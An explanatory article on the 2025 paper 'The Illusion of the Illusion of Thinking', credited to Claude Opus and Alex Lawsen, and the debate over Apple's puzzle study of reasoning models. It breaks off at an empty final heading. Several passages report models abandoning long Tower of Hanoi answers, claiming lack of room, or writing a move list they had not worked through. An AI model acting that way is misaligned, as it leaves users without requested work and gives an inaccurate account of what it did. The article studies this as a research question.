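# "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking": the reply to Apple credited to Claude Opus and Alex Lawsen

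## Apple's puzzle study and the reply to it

"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" is a paper of a few pages that appeared in June 2025 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. Its first version listed as authors Alex Lawsen and "C. Opus", short for Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic. It criticized a study by Apple researchers, "The Illusion of Thinking", which had reported that the AI systems known as reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. The reply attributed these failures to the tests. Many people shared it as a refutation before Lawsen explained that he had meant it as a joke. The scientist Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called it an "error-ridden joke", while Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, thought it had found real problems in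 Apple's work, and each description fits different parts of the reply.

### Reasoning models and their budgets

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and digits, commas and brackets use up tokens too. Each new token depends on the text before it and partly on chance, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another.

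A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. Quanta Magazine describes this working, the "chain of thought", as a stream of synthetic text. When Apple's researchers write that a model "thinks" more or less, they mean that its chain of thought has more or fewer tokens.

Whoever runs the model sets a token budget, which is the most tokens the model may write in one response. The working and the answer both count toward this budget, so a model that has used 60,000 of its 64,000 tokens on working has 4,000 left for the answer.

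### Four puzzles that grow

Researchers usually test such models on mathematics and coding problems. Shojaee and colleagues, the Apple team, objected that these problems may have been in the models' training data, and that scoring only the final answers doesn't show how the models reached them. They used puzzles instead, because an experimenter can increase a puzzle's size, N, one step at a time while keeping the rules the same.

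Apple's researchers used four puzzles. Most of the later argument concerns Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, N red checkers and N blue ones face each other along a row with one empty square between them, and the two colors have to change places. A checker may only move forward, by sliding into the empty square or jumping over one checker of the other color into it, and the shortest solution takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, the solver ferries N pairs of people over a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. In Blocks World, the solver takes apart two stacks of lettered blocks and builds a single stack that alternates blocks from the two, and the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

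The team compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without long reasoning. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each had a budget of 64,000 tokens, and outsiders could read their reasoning, which the team needed for part of its analysis. The team also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, mainly to measure its accuracy.

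The team took 25 samples per model for each size of each puzzle. The prompt required a full written move list as the answer, and also a complete list whenever the model tried a solution in its working. A simulator, a program that knows the puzzle's rules, then played the list through from the starting position, checking every move and comparing the final position with the goal. A solution could be longer than necessary and still pass, but a single illegal move made it fail.

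A model that gets none of 25 samples right could still have a true success rate of up to about 11%, by the usual 95% bound. But Apple's results show zeros at successive puzzle sizes, so bad luck is unlikely to explain them.

### Tower of Hanoi

The puzzle has three pegs in a row, and the first holds N disks of different sizes, stacked in order with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on the third peg. Each move shifts a single disk, which must have nothing on top of it, and no disk may ever rest on a smaller one. Apple numbered the pegs 0, 1 and 2 and the disks from 1 (the smallest) upward, and gave the models this seven-move solution for three disks as an example. The last three columns show the disks on each peg after each move, from bottom to top.

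| Move | Disk | From | To | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3, 2 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | – |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | – | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | – | – | 3, 2, 1 |

In the answer format each move becomes a bracketed triple of disk, starting peg and destination, so the list opens with [1, 0, 2].

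Disk 3 can leave its peg only when nothing lies on top of it, and it can land only on an empty peg, so both smaller disks must first be together on the spare peg. Getting them there is a two-disk puzzle, which takes three moves. Disk 3 then moves once, on move 4, and moving the two smaller disks onto it takes three more moves.

The same holds for any number of disks. Write T(N) for the fewest moves that solve the puzzle with N disks. The solver has to shift N − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest, and shift the N − 1 disks again:

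T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1.

The minimum number of moves for N disks is T(N) = 2^N − 1, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. Eight disks need 255 moves, ten need 1,023 and twelve need 4,095.

So the solution gets longer very quickly as disks are added, but the puzzle doesn't get conceptually harder. The same method works for three disks and for twelve, and a beginner could write a program to carry it out. A large N mostly requires thousands of steps without a mistake, and people who disagree about Apple's results often disagree about whether that counts as reasoning.

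### What Apple found

The results fell into three ranges by puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did better than the reasoning models given the same amount of computing. On medium-sized puzzles, the longer reasoning helped, and the reasoning models did better. On larger ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or close to it, which Apple called collapse.

In Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at about eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, reads Apple's chart as showing that the model got less than 80% right with seven disks and hardly any with eight. DeepSeek-R1 still got 18.2% right with eight disks and failed completely with nine.

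Solution length alone does not predict where the models fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write the 31 moves for five disks in Tower of Hanoi, yet it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. It also failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers a side, which takes 24. Apple suggests that the web holds few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, so the models may have seen little of them in training. That is a sensible guess, but it weakens the paper's argument, because if familiarity affects the score, N measures difficulty only within one puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues accept this and say they track complexity mostly to compare sizes of the same puzzle.

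As N rose, the reasoning models at first wrote more working, as one would expect. Near the point of collapse they began to write less, although most of their budget was still unspent. This surprised Apple's researchers more than any other finding. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Apple read it as a sign of a built-in limit on how far this kind of reasoning scales. But a model that had learned to cut long, tedious jobs short would also write less, and the token counts are consistent with both explanations.

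The team also examined the models' reasoning, mostly that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, the correct solution tended to appear early, and the model then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium-difficulty puzzles, the correct solution came after wrong attempts. On hard puzzles, no correct solution appeared. The November 2025 revision of the Apple paper includes an example in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves Tower of Hanoi with two disks, which takes three moves, and then goes over the same solution six more times.

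The timing of the first mistake was also odd. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got more than 100 moves into the ten-disk puzzle before its first error, but made one before move 50 with twelve disks. A program following the standard method would not do that. Apple took it as evidence that the models apply their knowledge of the puzzle inconsistently across puzzle sizes.

Then there was the experiment in which the researchers gave the solution away. They put the standard recursive method for Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, in pseudocode, so that the model had only to follow it. Collapse came at roughly the same number of disks. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, pointed Marcus to this result as the reason why the paper is about more than solving puzzles. It is probably the strongest thing in the study, since a model that fails with the method in front of it is not failing for want of the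 method. (A model that already knew the method from its training would have gained nothing from the prompt either, so the result says more about carrying out steps than about finding them.)

The revised paper repeats the experiment with Checker Jumping and gets the same result. The repeat is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model following the Checker Jumping pseudocode still has to search for the solution. That pseudocode tries a move and backs up if the move leads nowhere, whereas the Tower of Hanoi pseudocode fixes every move in advance.

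### How people read it

Public accounts of the study were much simpler. One social media post, with about 12 million views, announced that Apple had proved that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all", and MobileSyrup ran nearly the same claim as a headline, *Apple research suggests AI reasoning models don't actually reason*. Apple had tested a few models on four puzzles, without letting them run code, and the design could not distinguish reasoning from very good pattern matching. Apple's researchers list the narrowness of the puzzles among the study's limitations.

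They did invite the reading, though, by calling the thinking an illusion in the title and suggesting in the conclusion that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Mirzadeh went further in the exchange with Marcus, saying of the models that "their process is not logical and intelligent". Within weeks, models of the same general kind were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Quanta Magazine noted with some bewilderment.

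### The reply

The reply disputes the inference from "the model did not produce a correct move list" to "the model cannot reason" on three grounds. First, it argues that long Tower of Hanoi answers risk exceeding the token budget, and that some of the models' outputs mention the limit. Second, Apple's automatic grading treats an answer that stops for such a practical reason as a failure of reasoning. Third, River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs have no solution because the boat is too small, so Apple marked models down for not solving them.

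"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" includes one small experiment, in which several models were asked to write a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves instead of listing the moves themselves. It reports high accuracy at sizes where Apple had found total failure, and concludes that Apple's tests did not distinguish reasoning from typing out an answer.

The reply's claims differ greatly in quality. Anyone willing to work through a River Crossing puzzle can check whether it has a solution. The objection about token budgets depends on how many tokens a move list takes and whether the models were near the limit when they went wrong.

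The papers appeared in this order:

- **Early June 2025.** Apple's researchers post "The Illusion of Thinking".
- **10 June 2025.** The first version of the reply, by C. Opus and A. Lawsen.
- **16 June 2025.** The second version of the reply, with corrections and with Lawsen as its only author. On the same day Kellogg was already quoting an essay in which Lawsen described the paper as intended satire.
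- **November 2025.** The revised Apple paper.

The reply's arXiv listing is now titled "Comment on The Illusion of Thinking", followed by the rest of Apple's subtitle, so people looking for the reply may miss it. They may also confuse it with *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, a separate commentary from the same month by three Pfizer researchers, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025). Nobody has suggested that this commentary was a joke. Its authors also argue that the way Apple ran the experiment undermines its conclusion, but they praise the study's rigor.

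The revised Apple paper answers its critics in a question-and-answer appendix, without naming any of them. Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks to address the concern about token budgets. They also removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They reran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its choice of tokens, and it still collapsed. They kept their main conclusion, arguing that the models had already failed on puzzles much smaller than the ones removed.

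## The argument that output limits caused the Tower of Hanoi failures

The reply's argument about Tower of Hanoi depends on how many tokens the models needed to solve the puzzle with eight disks, which is about where their accuracy collapsed. The formula in the reply's first version gives about 325,000 tokens, five times the models' budget of 64,000. The formula in the second version gives about 2,550, well within the budget.

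### The first calculation

The first version put the tokens needed for N disks at

T(N) ≈ 5(2^N − 1)² + C,

where T now counts tokens instead of moves, and C is a fixed allowance for setting up the problem and formatting the answer. The square comes from assuming that the model writes its whole move list again after every move: a list of one move, then of two, and so on up to the full M = 2^N − 1. That adds up to M(M + 1)/2 moves, or roughly M²/2, and at ten tokens a move it makes 5M² tokens.

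The assumption came from one line of Apple's prompt. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, told the models that when they explored potential solutions in their working, they should "always include the corresponding complete list of moves". This most naturally means one list for each solution the model tries, rather than a new list after each move.

The first version also contains calculation errors. It lists the largest solvable puzzle as "7–8" disks for a budget of 64,000 tokens and "8" for 100,000. By its own formula, six disks need 5 × 63² = 19,845 tokens, seven need 5 × 127² = 80,645, and eight need 5 × 255² = 325,125, so the limits should be six disks for 64,000 tokens and seven for 100,000.

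The slip may have come from the number of tokens assumed per move. The first version of *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* gave this as five, but its formula used ten, as Lawsen (2025) concedes in an appendix to the second version. At five tokens per move, the cutoffs are about 7.3 and 7.6 disks, which generous rounding turns into the printed figures.

The puzzle sizes printed as limits almost exactly matched those at which the models Apple tested collapsed, which made the token budget look like the cause. With the arithmetic corrected, the formula implies that the models couldn't have solved some puzzles they did solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved seven-disk puzzles on 64,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 solved some with eight disks, so neither can have been rewriting the list of moves at every step.

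### The second calculation

Several readers pointed out that on large puzzles the models go straight to the final list. The second version therefore counts the list once:

T(N) ≈ 10(2^N − 1) + C.

Lawsen checked the figure of ten tokens per move with OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The last column of the table below shows the tokens left from a 64,000-token budget after one list of moves, divided by the number of moves.

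| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Share of budget | Tokens left for working, per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% | 494 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 241 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 53 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | 6 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | none |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% | none |

The largest Tower of Hanoi puzzle whose full list of moves fits in 64,000 tokens has twelve disks, and a limit of 100,000 tokens allows thirteen. Apple's original study went up to twenty disks, so the models were bound to score zero on the largest puzzles however well they reasoned. Apple's revised paper stops at twelve disks.

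But a model that works the puzzle out needs tokens for its reasoning as well as for the list of moves. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made this point in a post that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, saying that many of Apple's puzzles would take far more than 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The last column of the table shows roughly where this starts to matter. With eight disks, a model has about 240 tokens of working for each move, enough to write down where every disk stands. With twelve, it has about six, fewer than it takes to write the move itself. Apple's prompt also asked for the list in the working, and two copies of the list for twelve disks take 81,900 tokens. So even when reasoning is counted, the token objection applies to eleven or twelve disks and perhaps ten, but not to eight.

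In a footnote to the second version, Lawsen says that a human who read a draft before publication suggested the squared formula. Claude Opus had written that entire section of the draft and had assumed that the tokens rise in proportion to the number of moves. It was following an analysis by the social media user @scaling01, who had rerun Apple's test. The human's suggestion replaced this correct assumption with a wrong one. Lawsen found this ironic because most commenters had insisted that the paper's mistakes must be AI hallucinations.

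### Did the models choose to stop?

The eight-disk list took up only 4% of the budget, so the budget could not explain the collapse. Lawsen noticed this and changed the explanation. Most models failed before nine disks, well short of the limit, and he inferred that they were choosing to cut their answers short, "whether due to actual token limits or perceived ones". He wrote that the high-level conclusion remained unchanged, but the first version had argued that the answers could not fit, so the new claim needs its own evidence.

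The reply quotes one output from @scaling01's rerun, in which a model stops with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen doesn't say which model it was, how many disks the puzzle had or how often this happened.

Other people's trials are more informative. Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave DeepSeek-R1 some of Apple's prompts. With ten disks, the model worked out that it needed 1,023 moves, wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", and looked for a shortcut but failed to find one. On smaller puzzles it wrote a paragraph or two about how tedious the job would be and then did it. Goedecke concludes that past eight or nine disks the test measures whether a model can invent a shortcut rather than whether it can work through the method. This would also explain why the models wrote shorter reasoning on the hardest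 puzzles. He had looked only at DeepSeek-R1 and said he would concede the point if other models behaved differently.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have behaved similarly. The LessWrong essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* describes its writer's rerun of the Tower of Hanoi test. With nine or more disks, the model wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list in the requested format without reasoning through it. In posts that thezvi quotes, @scaling01 put the change at about seven disks.

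These accounts differ from Lawsen's in an important way. He describes models that understand the pattern and leave out the remaining moves, so the moves they do list would still be correct. In the LessWrong trial, the model produced a list without working through the moves, and the list was wrong.

Apple's data on first errors fit the second picture better. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 or move 50 of 255 (the revised paper gives both figures), and with ten disks within about the first 100 of 1,023. At ten tokens a move, that is 400 to 1,000 tokens into the list. Shojaee and colleagues use this to argue that context limits did not cause the failures. The early errors do rule out the claim that the answers ran out of room, and they count against the idea that the models were writing correct lists and stopping partway. They don't rule out that a model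 gave up on working through the puzzle before it wrote the list, since a list written without that working would probably go wrong early too.

Apple filtered out responses that didn't follow the requested format but didn't report how many. If the filter removed the answers that stopped early, Apple never scored them as failures, and Lawsen's complaint about the grading doesn't apply. If those answers stayed in, some of the zero scores may be refusals.

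Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, calls the token objection a clever observation and a partial truth. He grants that the answer for 12 disks would be too long for some models, and that Apple should have addressed this. But the models also failed with eight disks, where the 255 moves fit easily. His essay was published by 15 June, when the programmer Willison (2025) linked to it in a post of the same title, so it predates the second version and doesn't address the claim about stopping. Marcus also argues that an output limit is a defect of language models, since conventional programs solve the puzzle without such a limit. That may be a good reason not to rely on a language model for such jobs, but it doesn't explain why the models failed at eight disks.

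A year later, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of whether models give up. In *Lost in Context*, they gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to twelve disks, 30 at each size, all within the models' output limits. A panel of language models then checked the working for statements that the task was too long. The team classed a failure as "anxiety-driven" if the model abandoned the task and claimed it lacked room, and as a capability failure if the model tried and got it wrong.

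| Model | Failures by giving up | Failures by wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

This is the best evidence for Lawsen's second explanation, and it is strongest for the two models that Apple studied most closely. Both refused the hardest puzzles almost every time. The other four mostly attempted them and got them wrong, so the explanation does not apply to reasoning models in general.

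It also leaves open whether the models would have succeeded if they had kept going. Igbinedion and colleagues partly tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They trained it further on reasoning that had reached a correct answer without complaints about length. On seven-disk puzzles, which the training had left out, the measured rate of such complaints fell from 0.63 to 0.34. Accuracy rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, or from one solved puzzle to two out of 30. This model, at least, couldn't have solved most of the puzzles it had been giving up on.

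### One wrong token

The reply also makes an argument that could explain the collapse even if the models neither ran out of room nor stopped early. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single wrong token spoils the answer, the chance of a flawless answer of T tokens is p^T. For 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a ten-disk move list, the reply correctly calculates this chance as under 37% when p is 0.9999 and under 0.005% when p is 0.999. For the 2,550 tokens of an eight-disk list, the same values of p give 77% and 8%.

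Lawsen raises this but rejects it because it assumes models cannot recognize their limitations and adapt to them, and he takes the "I'll stop here" output as proof that they can. He dismisses it too quickly, because the formula produces a curve very similar to those in Apple's charts. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the list, and doubling T squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one size would succeed 81% of the time at the next, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. On a chart this looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model's reliability per token hasn't changed.

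Apple's numbers fit a constant error rate for DeepSeek-R1 but not for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 got 18.2% with eight disks, so the formula predicts about 3% with nine. That is less than one expected success in 25 samples, so a score of zero is unsurprising. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet got just under 80% with seven disks, as Marcus read the chart, the formula predicts around 60% with eight, but the model solved hardly any. Something else must have changed between seven and eight disks. The obvious candidate is the switch to writing out moves without working through them, which @scaling01 saw at about seven disks.

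Apple tested a related idea, that randomness in choosing tokens causes the collapse, by rerunning DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always choose the most probable token. With eight disks, its accuracy fell from 18.2% to zero. (No number of correct answers out of 25 samples gives 18.2%, so the figure may stand for something like 4 out of 22 after filtering.) In Blocks World with four blocks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.1% with random sampling and collapsed without it.

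So Shojaee and colleagues are right that unlucky draws of improbable tokens are not the main cause. But a model can also err because the token it rates most probable is wrong. Such errors also accumulate over a long list, and setting the temperature to zero neither removes them nor stops a model from giving up. Apple's Tower of Hanoi also has only one starting position for each N. Without randomness, a model should write nearly the same text on every run, so a score of zero is closer to one failure than to 25. The 18.2% shows that DeepSeek-R1 could sometimes write out an eight-disk solution without an illegal move.

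### Later work on long execution

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant error rate per token fits the data poorly. They propose that small errors accumulate in the model's attention mechanism, the part that determines how much weight each earlier token gets, until a wrong token wins out. Because a repetitive task keeps feeding in similar tokens, the errors tend to push in the same direction instead of canceling. For a task of length c, they derive an accuracy of

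a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and complete gamma functions. With q = 2 this simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). Accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then drops steeply. A model with 80% accuracy at one length would have 33% at twice that length, against 64% under a constant error rate.

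Raju and Netrapalli's Tower of Hanoi test asked models for the first c moves of the ten-disk puzzle. They relabeled the disks at random so that a memorized solution wouldn't help, and supplied a rule for finding which disk to move at each step. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed as c grew, roughly as the formula predicts. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence that accumulated small errors, rather than a failure of reasoning, caused Apple's result. The fit is good, but the formula has two adjustable numbers, so other explanations could fit too. For example, accuracy might follow a similar curve if a model gave up more often on longer lists.

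In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separate planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words, then supplied words and asked for a running total, a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning, still fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The error rate per turn rose as the task went on, and it rose faster when the researchers planted mistakes in the earlier answers. Planted mistakes did not have this effect on reasoning models, which also lasted much longer. In a single response, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

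Their mathematics also shows that a small difference in accuracy per step can decide whether a model succeeds at a long task. If every step succeeds with probability p, the longest task a model completes half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. To solve eight disks half the time, a model must get 99.73% of its moves right, and for ten disks it needs 99.93%. A test of single moves would hardly detect that difference of 0.2 percentage points.

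Sinha and colleagues think that Apple mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning, since the models begin by following the right plan. That is plausible, although adding numbers is a different task from moving disks, and completing 2,100 additions doesn't show that GPT-5 can solve the puzzle with eleven disks. A result in *LEAD* (2026) also makes the distinction between reasoning and execution less clear. When o4-mini went wrong in Checker Jumping, it had mostly picked a proper move and then updated the board incorrectly, but in Tower of Hanoi it mostly picked the wrong move. Whether picking the wrong move counts as bad planning or bad execution depends on how one thinks the model was picking its moves, which is roughly what the two sides disagree about.

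Newer models still show the pattern. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, including Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and then dropped abruptly as size increased, often by more than 50%. They treat an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching because they expect genuine algorithmic reasoning to degrade gradually. That test doesn't work for Tower of Hanoi. A model that follows the right method but gets one move in a thousand wrong on average would solve 77% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and under 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. Utsho and colleagues give the formula behind these numbers in their description of the puzzle.

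## The unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the request for code

Lawsen points out that in River Crossing, six pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people. This objection is easier to settle than the one about token budgets because it doesn't depend on how any model behaves.

### The rules and a small example

In the version Shojaee and colleagues used, a boat with room for k people has to carry N actors, each with their own agent, across a river. The boat can't cross empty. Because agents poach each other's clients, no actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too.

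The prompt included a solution for two pairs. Here a1 and a2 are the actors, and A1 and A2 are their agents.

| Crossing | In the boat | Direction | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A2, a2 | right | A1, a1 | A2, a2 |
| 2 | A2 | left | A1, a1, A2 | a2 |
| 3 | A1, A2 | right | a1 | A1, A2, a2 |
| 4 | A1 | left | A1, a1 | A2, a2 |
| 5 | A1, a1 | right | – | everyone |

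The third crossing is the least obvious. Both agents leave together, and a1 is safe because no agent remains on that bank.

### Why six pairs can't cross

The puzzle, with N pairs and a boat that holds k people, has a solution if k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) take this condition from earlier mathematical work. A boat for two can therefore move up to three pairs, a boat for three up to five, and a boat for four any number.

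With four seats, a simple routine works. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. No actor ever leaves their agent, and the routine takes 2N − 3 crossings.

A counting argument shows that six pairs can't cross in a boat with three seats. Whenever the boat has landed and there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. All six agents start on the left, and at most three can leave at once, so the first time there are agents on both banks, at least three pairs are still on the left and the boat is on the right. The boat has room for only one complete pair, so the return trip either brings the left bank up to at least four pairs or takes every agent back to the left, which undoes the progress. From four pairs, the next crossing can either take one pair over, which the next return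 trip reverses, or take all the agents off the left bank at once, which needs at least four seats. With five pairs, the left bank can go down to two pairs and back up to three, and three agents fit in the boat.

The main text of Apple's paper gives the boat two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for anything larger, and the study tested puzzles with six or more pairs. But the paper's appendix describes three seats as the usual choice for "larger puzzles (N ≤ 5)", which suggests that somebody on the team knew about the five-pair limit.

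Lawrence Chan, who works at the AI evaluation group METR according to the technology news site The Decoder, had raised the same objection as Lawsen in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. When a commenter pointed out the line in the appendix, Chan conceded that Apple might have used a bigger boat for six or more pairs. He also thought the person who specified the puzzle might have known the limit while the person who ran the experiments didn't. The main text describes what Apple did more plainly than the appendix does, and on that reading Lawsen is right. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger sizes, referred to changed "puzzle dynamics" and kept their conclusion.

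Removing every impossible River Crossing puzzle doesn't change where the collapse reported in "The Illusion of Thinking" occurs. The puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat can be solved in 11 crossings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a mistake as early as the fourth.

Lawsen also writes that models received zeros for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but he gives no example of a model doing this. Khan and colleagues gave River Crossing to OpenAI's o4-mini without tools. It found valid solutions only for trivial cases, and it sometimes concluded that solvable puzzles were "logically impossible". So even if a model did call the six-pair puzzle impossible, it might be right only by accident, because it says the same of hard puzzles that can be solved.

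In his own trials, Chan found that models did much better on three pairs when the prompt used one of the puzzle's better-known names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands". Solutions for three pairs are easy to find online, including on Wikipedia, so Apple was wrong to suppose that they are scarce, though solutions about actors and agents may well be. Chan also noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the correct answer after failing to reach it in their working, so they seem to have remembered it. He calls this the best case he can make for Apple's paper. The effect of the name is better evidence of pattern matching than Apple's own River Crossing scores, because changing the name changes only the story and not the rules.

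### A rerun with solvable puzzles

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council retested both disputed puzzles. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly modified versions of Apple's prompts and ran ten trials of each setting.

For River Crossing, they tested only solvable cases, with two to 100 pairs and a boat with two to four seats. Gemini had little trouble with two or four seats, whatever the number of pairs, and with four seats it reliably solved 100 pairs. It did worst with three seats and four or five pairs, and five pairs was harder than four. It also used the most tokens in these two cases.

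The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because repeatedly sending two pairs over and bringing one pair back solves the puzzle in 197 crossings. A model that has found this routine only has to keep count. With five pairs and three seats there is no such routine, and almost every plan runs into an illegal position. In explaining this, the team mistakenly describes puzzles with three seats and more than five pairs as having many solutions, when they have none by the condition stated earlier in the same paper.

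Still, the rerun weakens one of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs and two seats, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved such puzzles easily, so not all reasoning models shared the early failure on River Crossing, even in 2025.

The study's Tower of Hanoi results gave more support to Apple's position. To rule out output length as the cause of failure, the team asked Gemini for only a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position the last moves had reached. They tested three to ten disks. Success fell as disks were added, and the method failed consistently at around eight disks, much as the models Apple tested had when they wrote the whole list of moves at once.

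This is good evidence against the idea that a model fails at eight disks because the answer is too long to write at once. The average number of tokens per request also dropped once the puzzle got too hard, even though each request still required only a few moves. But splitting the answer into batches doesn't prevent accumulated errors, since one illegal move in any batch still makes the whole attempt fail. It also adds a difficulty, because a model starting mid-puzzle has to work out the next move from the position alone.

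In a second set-up, two copies of Gemini took turns proposing moves and shared a record of what had happened. This worked less well, with trouble starting at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

### Fifteen disks in a few lines of Lua

In the reply's own experiment, Lawsen avoided the long answer by asking models for a function in Lua, a small programming language, that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, with each answer under 5,000 tokens. He gives no scores or number of trials, and says in a footnote that he lacked the budget for a proper sample. He also calls these "the same models", but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in Apple's study.

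A correct solution-generating function can look like this:

```lua
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print(n, from, to)
  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end

hanoi(15, 0, 2, 1)
```

The function calls itself to move the smaller disks before and after it prints the largest disk's move. Running it prints all 32,767 moves. Changing 15 to 3 prints Apple's seven-move example, and changing it to 20 prints more than a million moves. The program is the same length every time, so 15 disks are no harder than three in this test. Lawsen's result therefore doesn't correct Apple's scores for 15 disks.

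The puzzle can test at least three abilities: knowing or finding the method, expressing it as a program, and carrying it out while keeping track of the disks for thousands of moves. Lawsen tested the first two, though a model could pass by remembering the program, which is a standard exercise in programming courses. Apple's experiment with the pseudocode in the prompt supplied the method and tested the third. The models passed Lawsen's test and failed Apple's, but the results don't contradict each other.

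So Lawsen's statement that the programs demonstrate "intact reasoning capabilities" goes too far. A better version of his test would change the puzzle's rules so that no standard program could solve it, and report how often each model got it right. Correct answers often don't show how a model reached them. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research from the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models used "surface-level 'shortcuts'" to do well on visual puzzles designed to test reasoning.

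Chan makes a stronger case for counting code as understanding. He concedes that no language model of the time could write out the 32,767 moves in Apple's format. But the models could program the method, explain it and offer shorter answers that fit, and he thinks this is evidence that they understood the problem. He adds that he would almost certainly make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves by hand and would write a script instead. He argues that by the logic of Apple's paper, this would mean he can't reason either.

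The wider disagreement is about what reasoning is. Chan rejects the choice between true reasoning and mere memorization. People catch balls without solving equations, and he thinks much of human thought consists of rules of thumb that worked before. He thinks it more useful to ask how far a model's rules of thumb carry over to new problems, and a failure to execute one algorithm by hand is weak evidence about that. This is a persuasive criticism of Apple's broad conclusion. But in his trial with the renamed River Crossing puzzle, the models' knowledge carried over badly to a problem that differed only in its characters.

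### Models with tools

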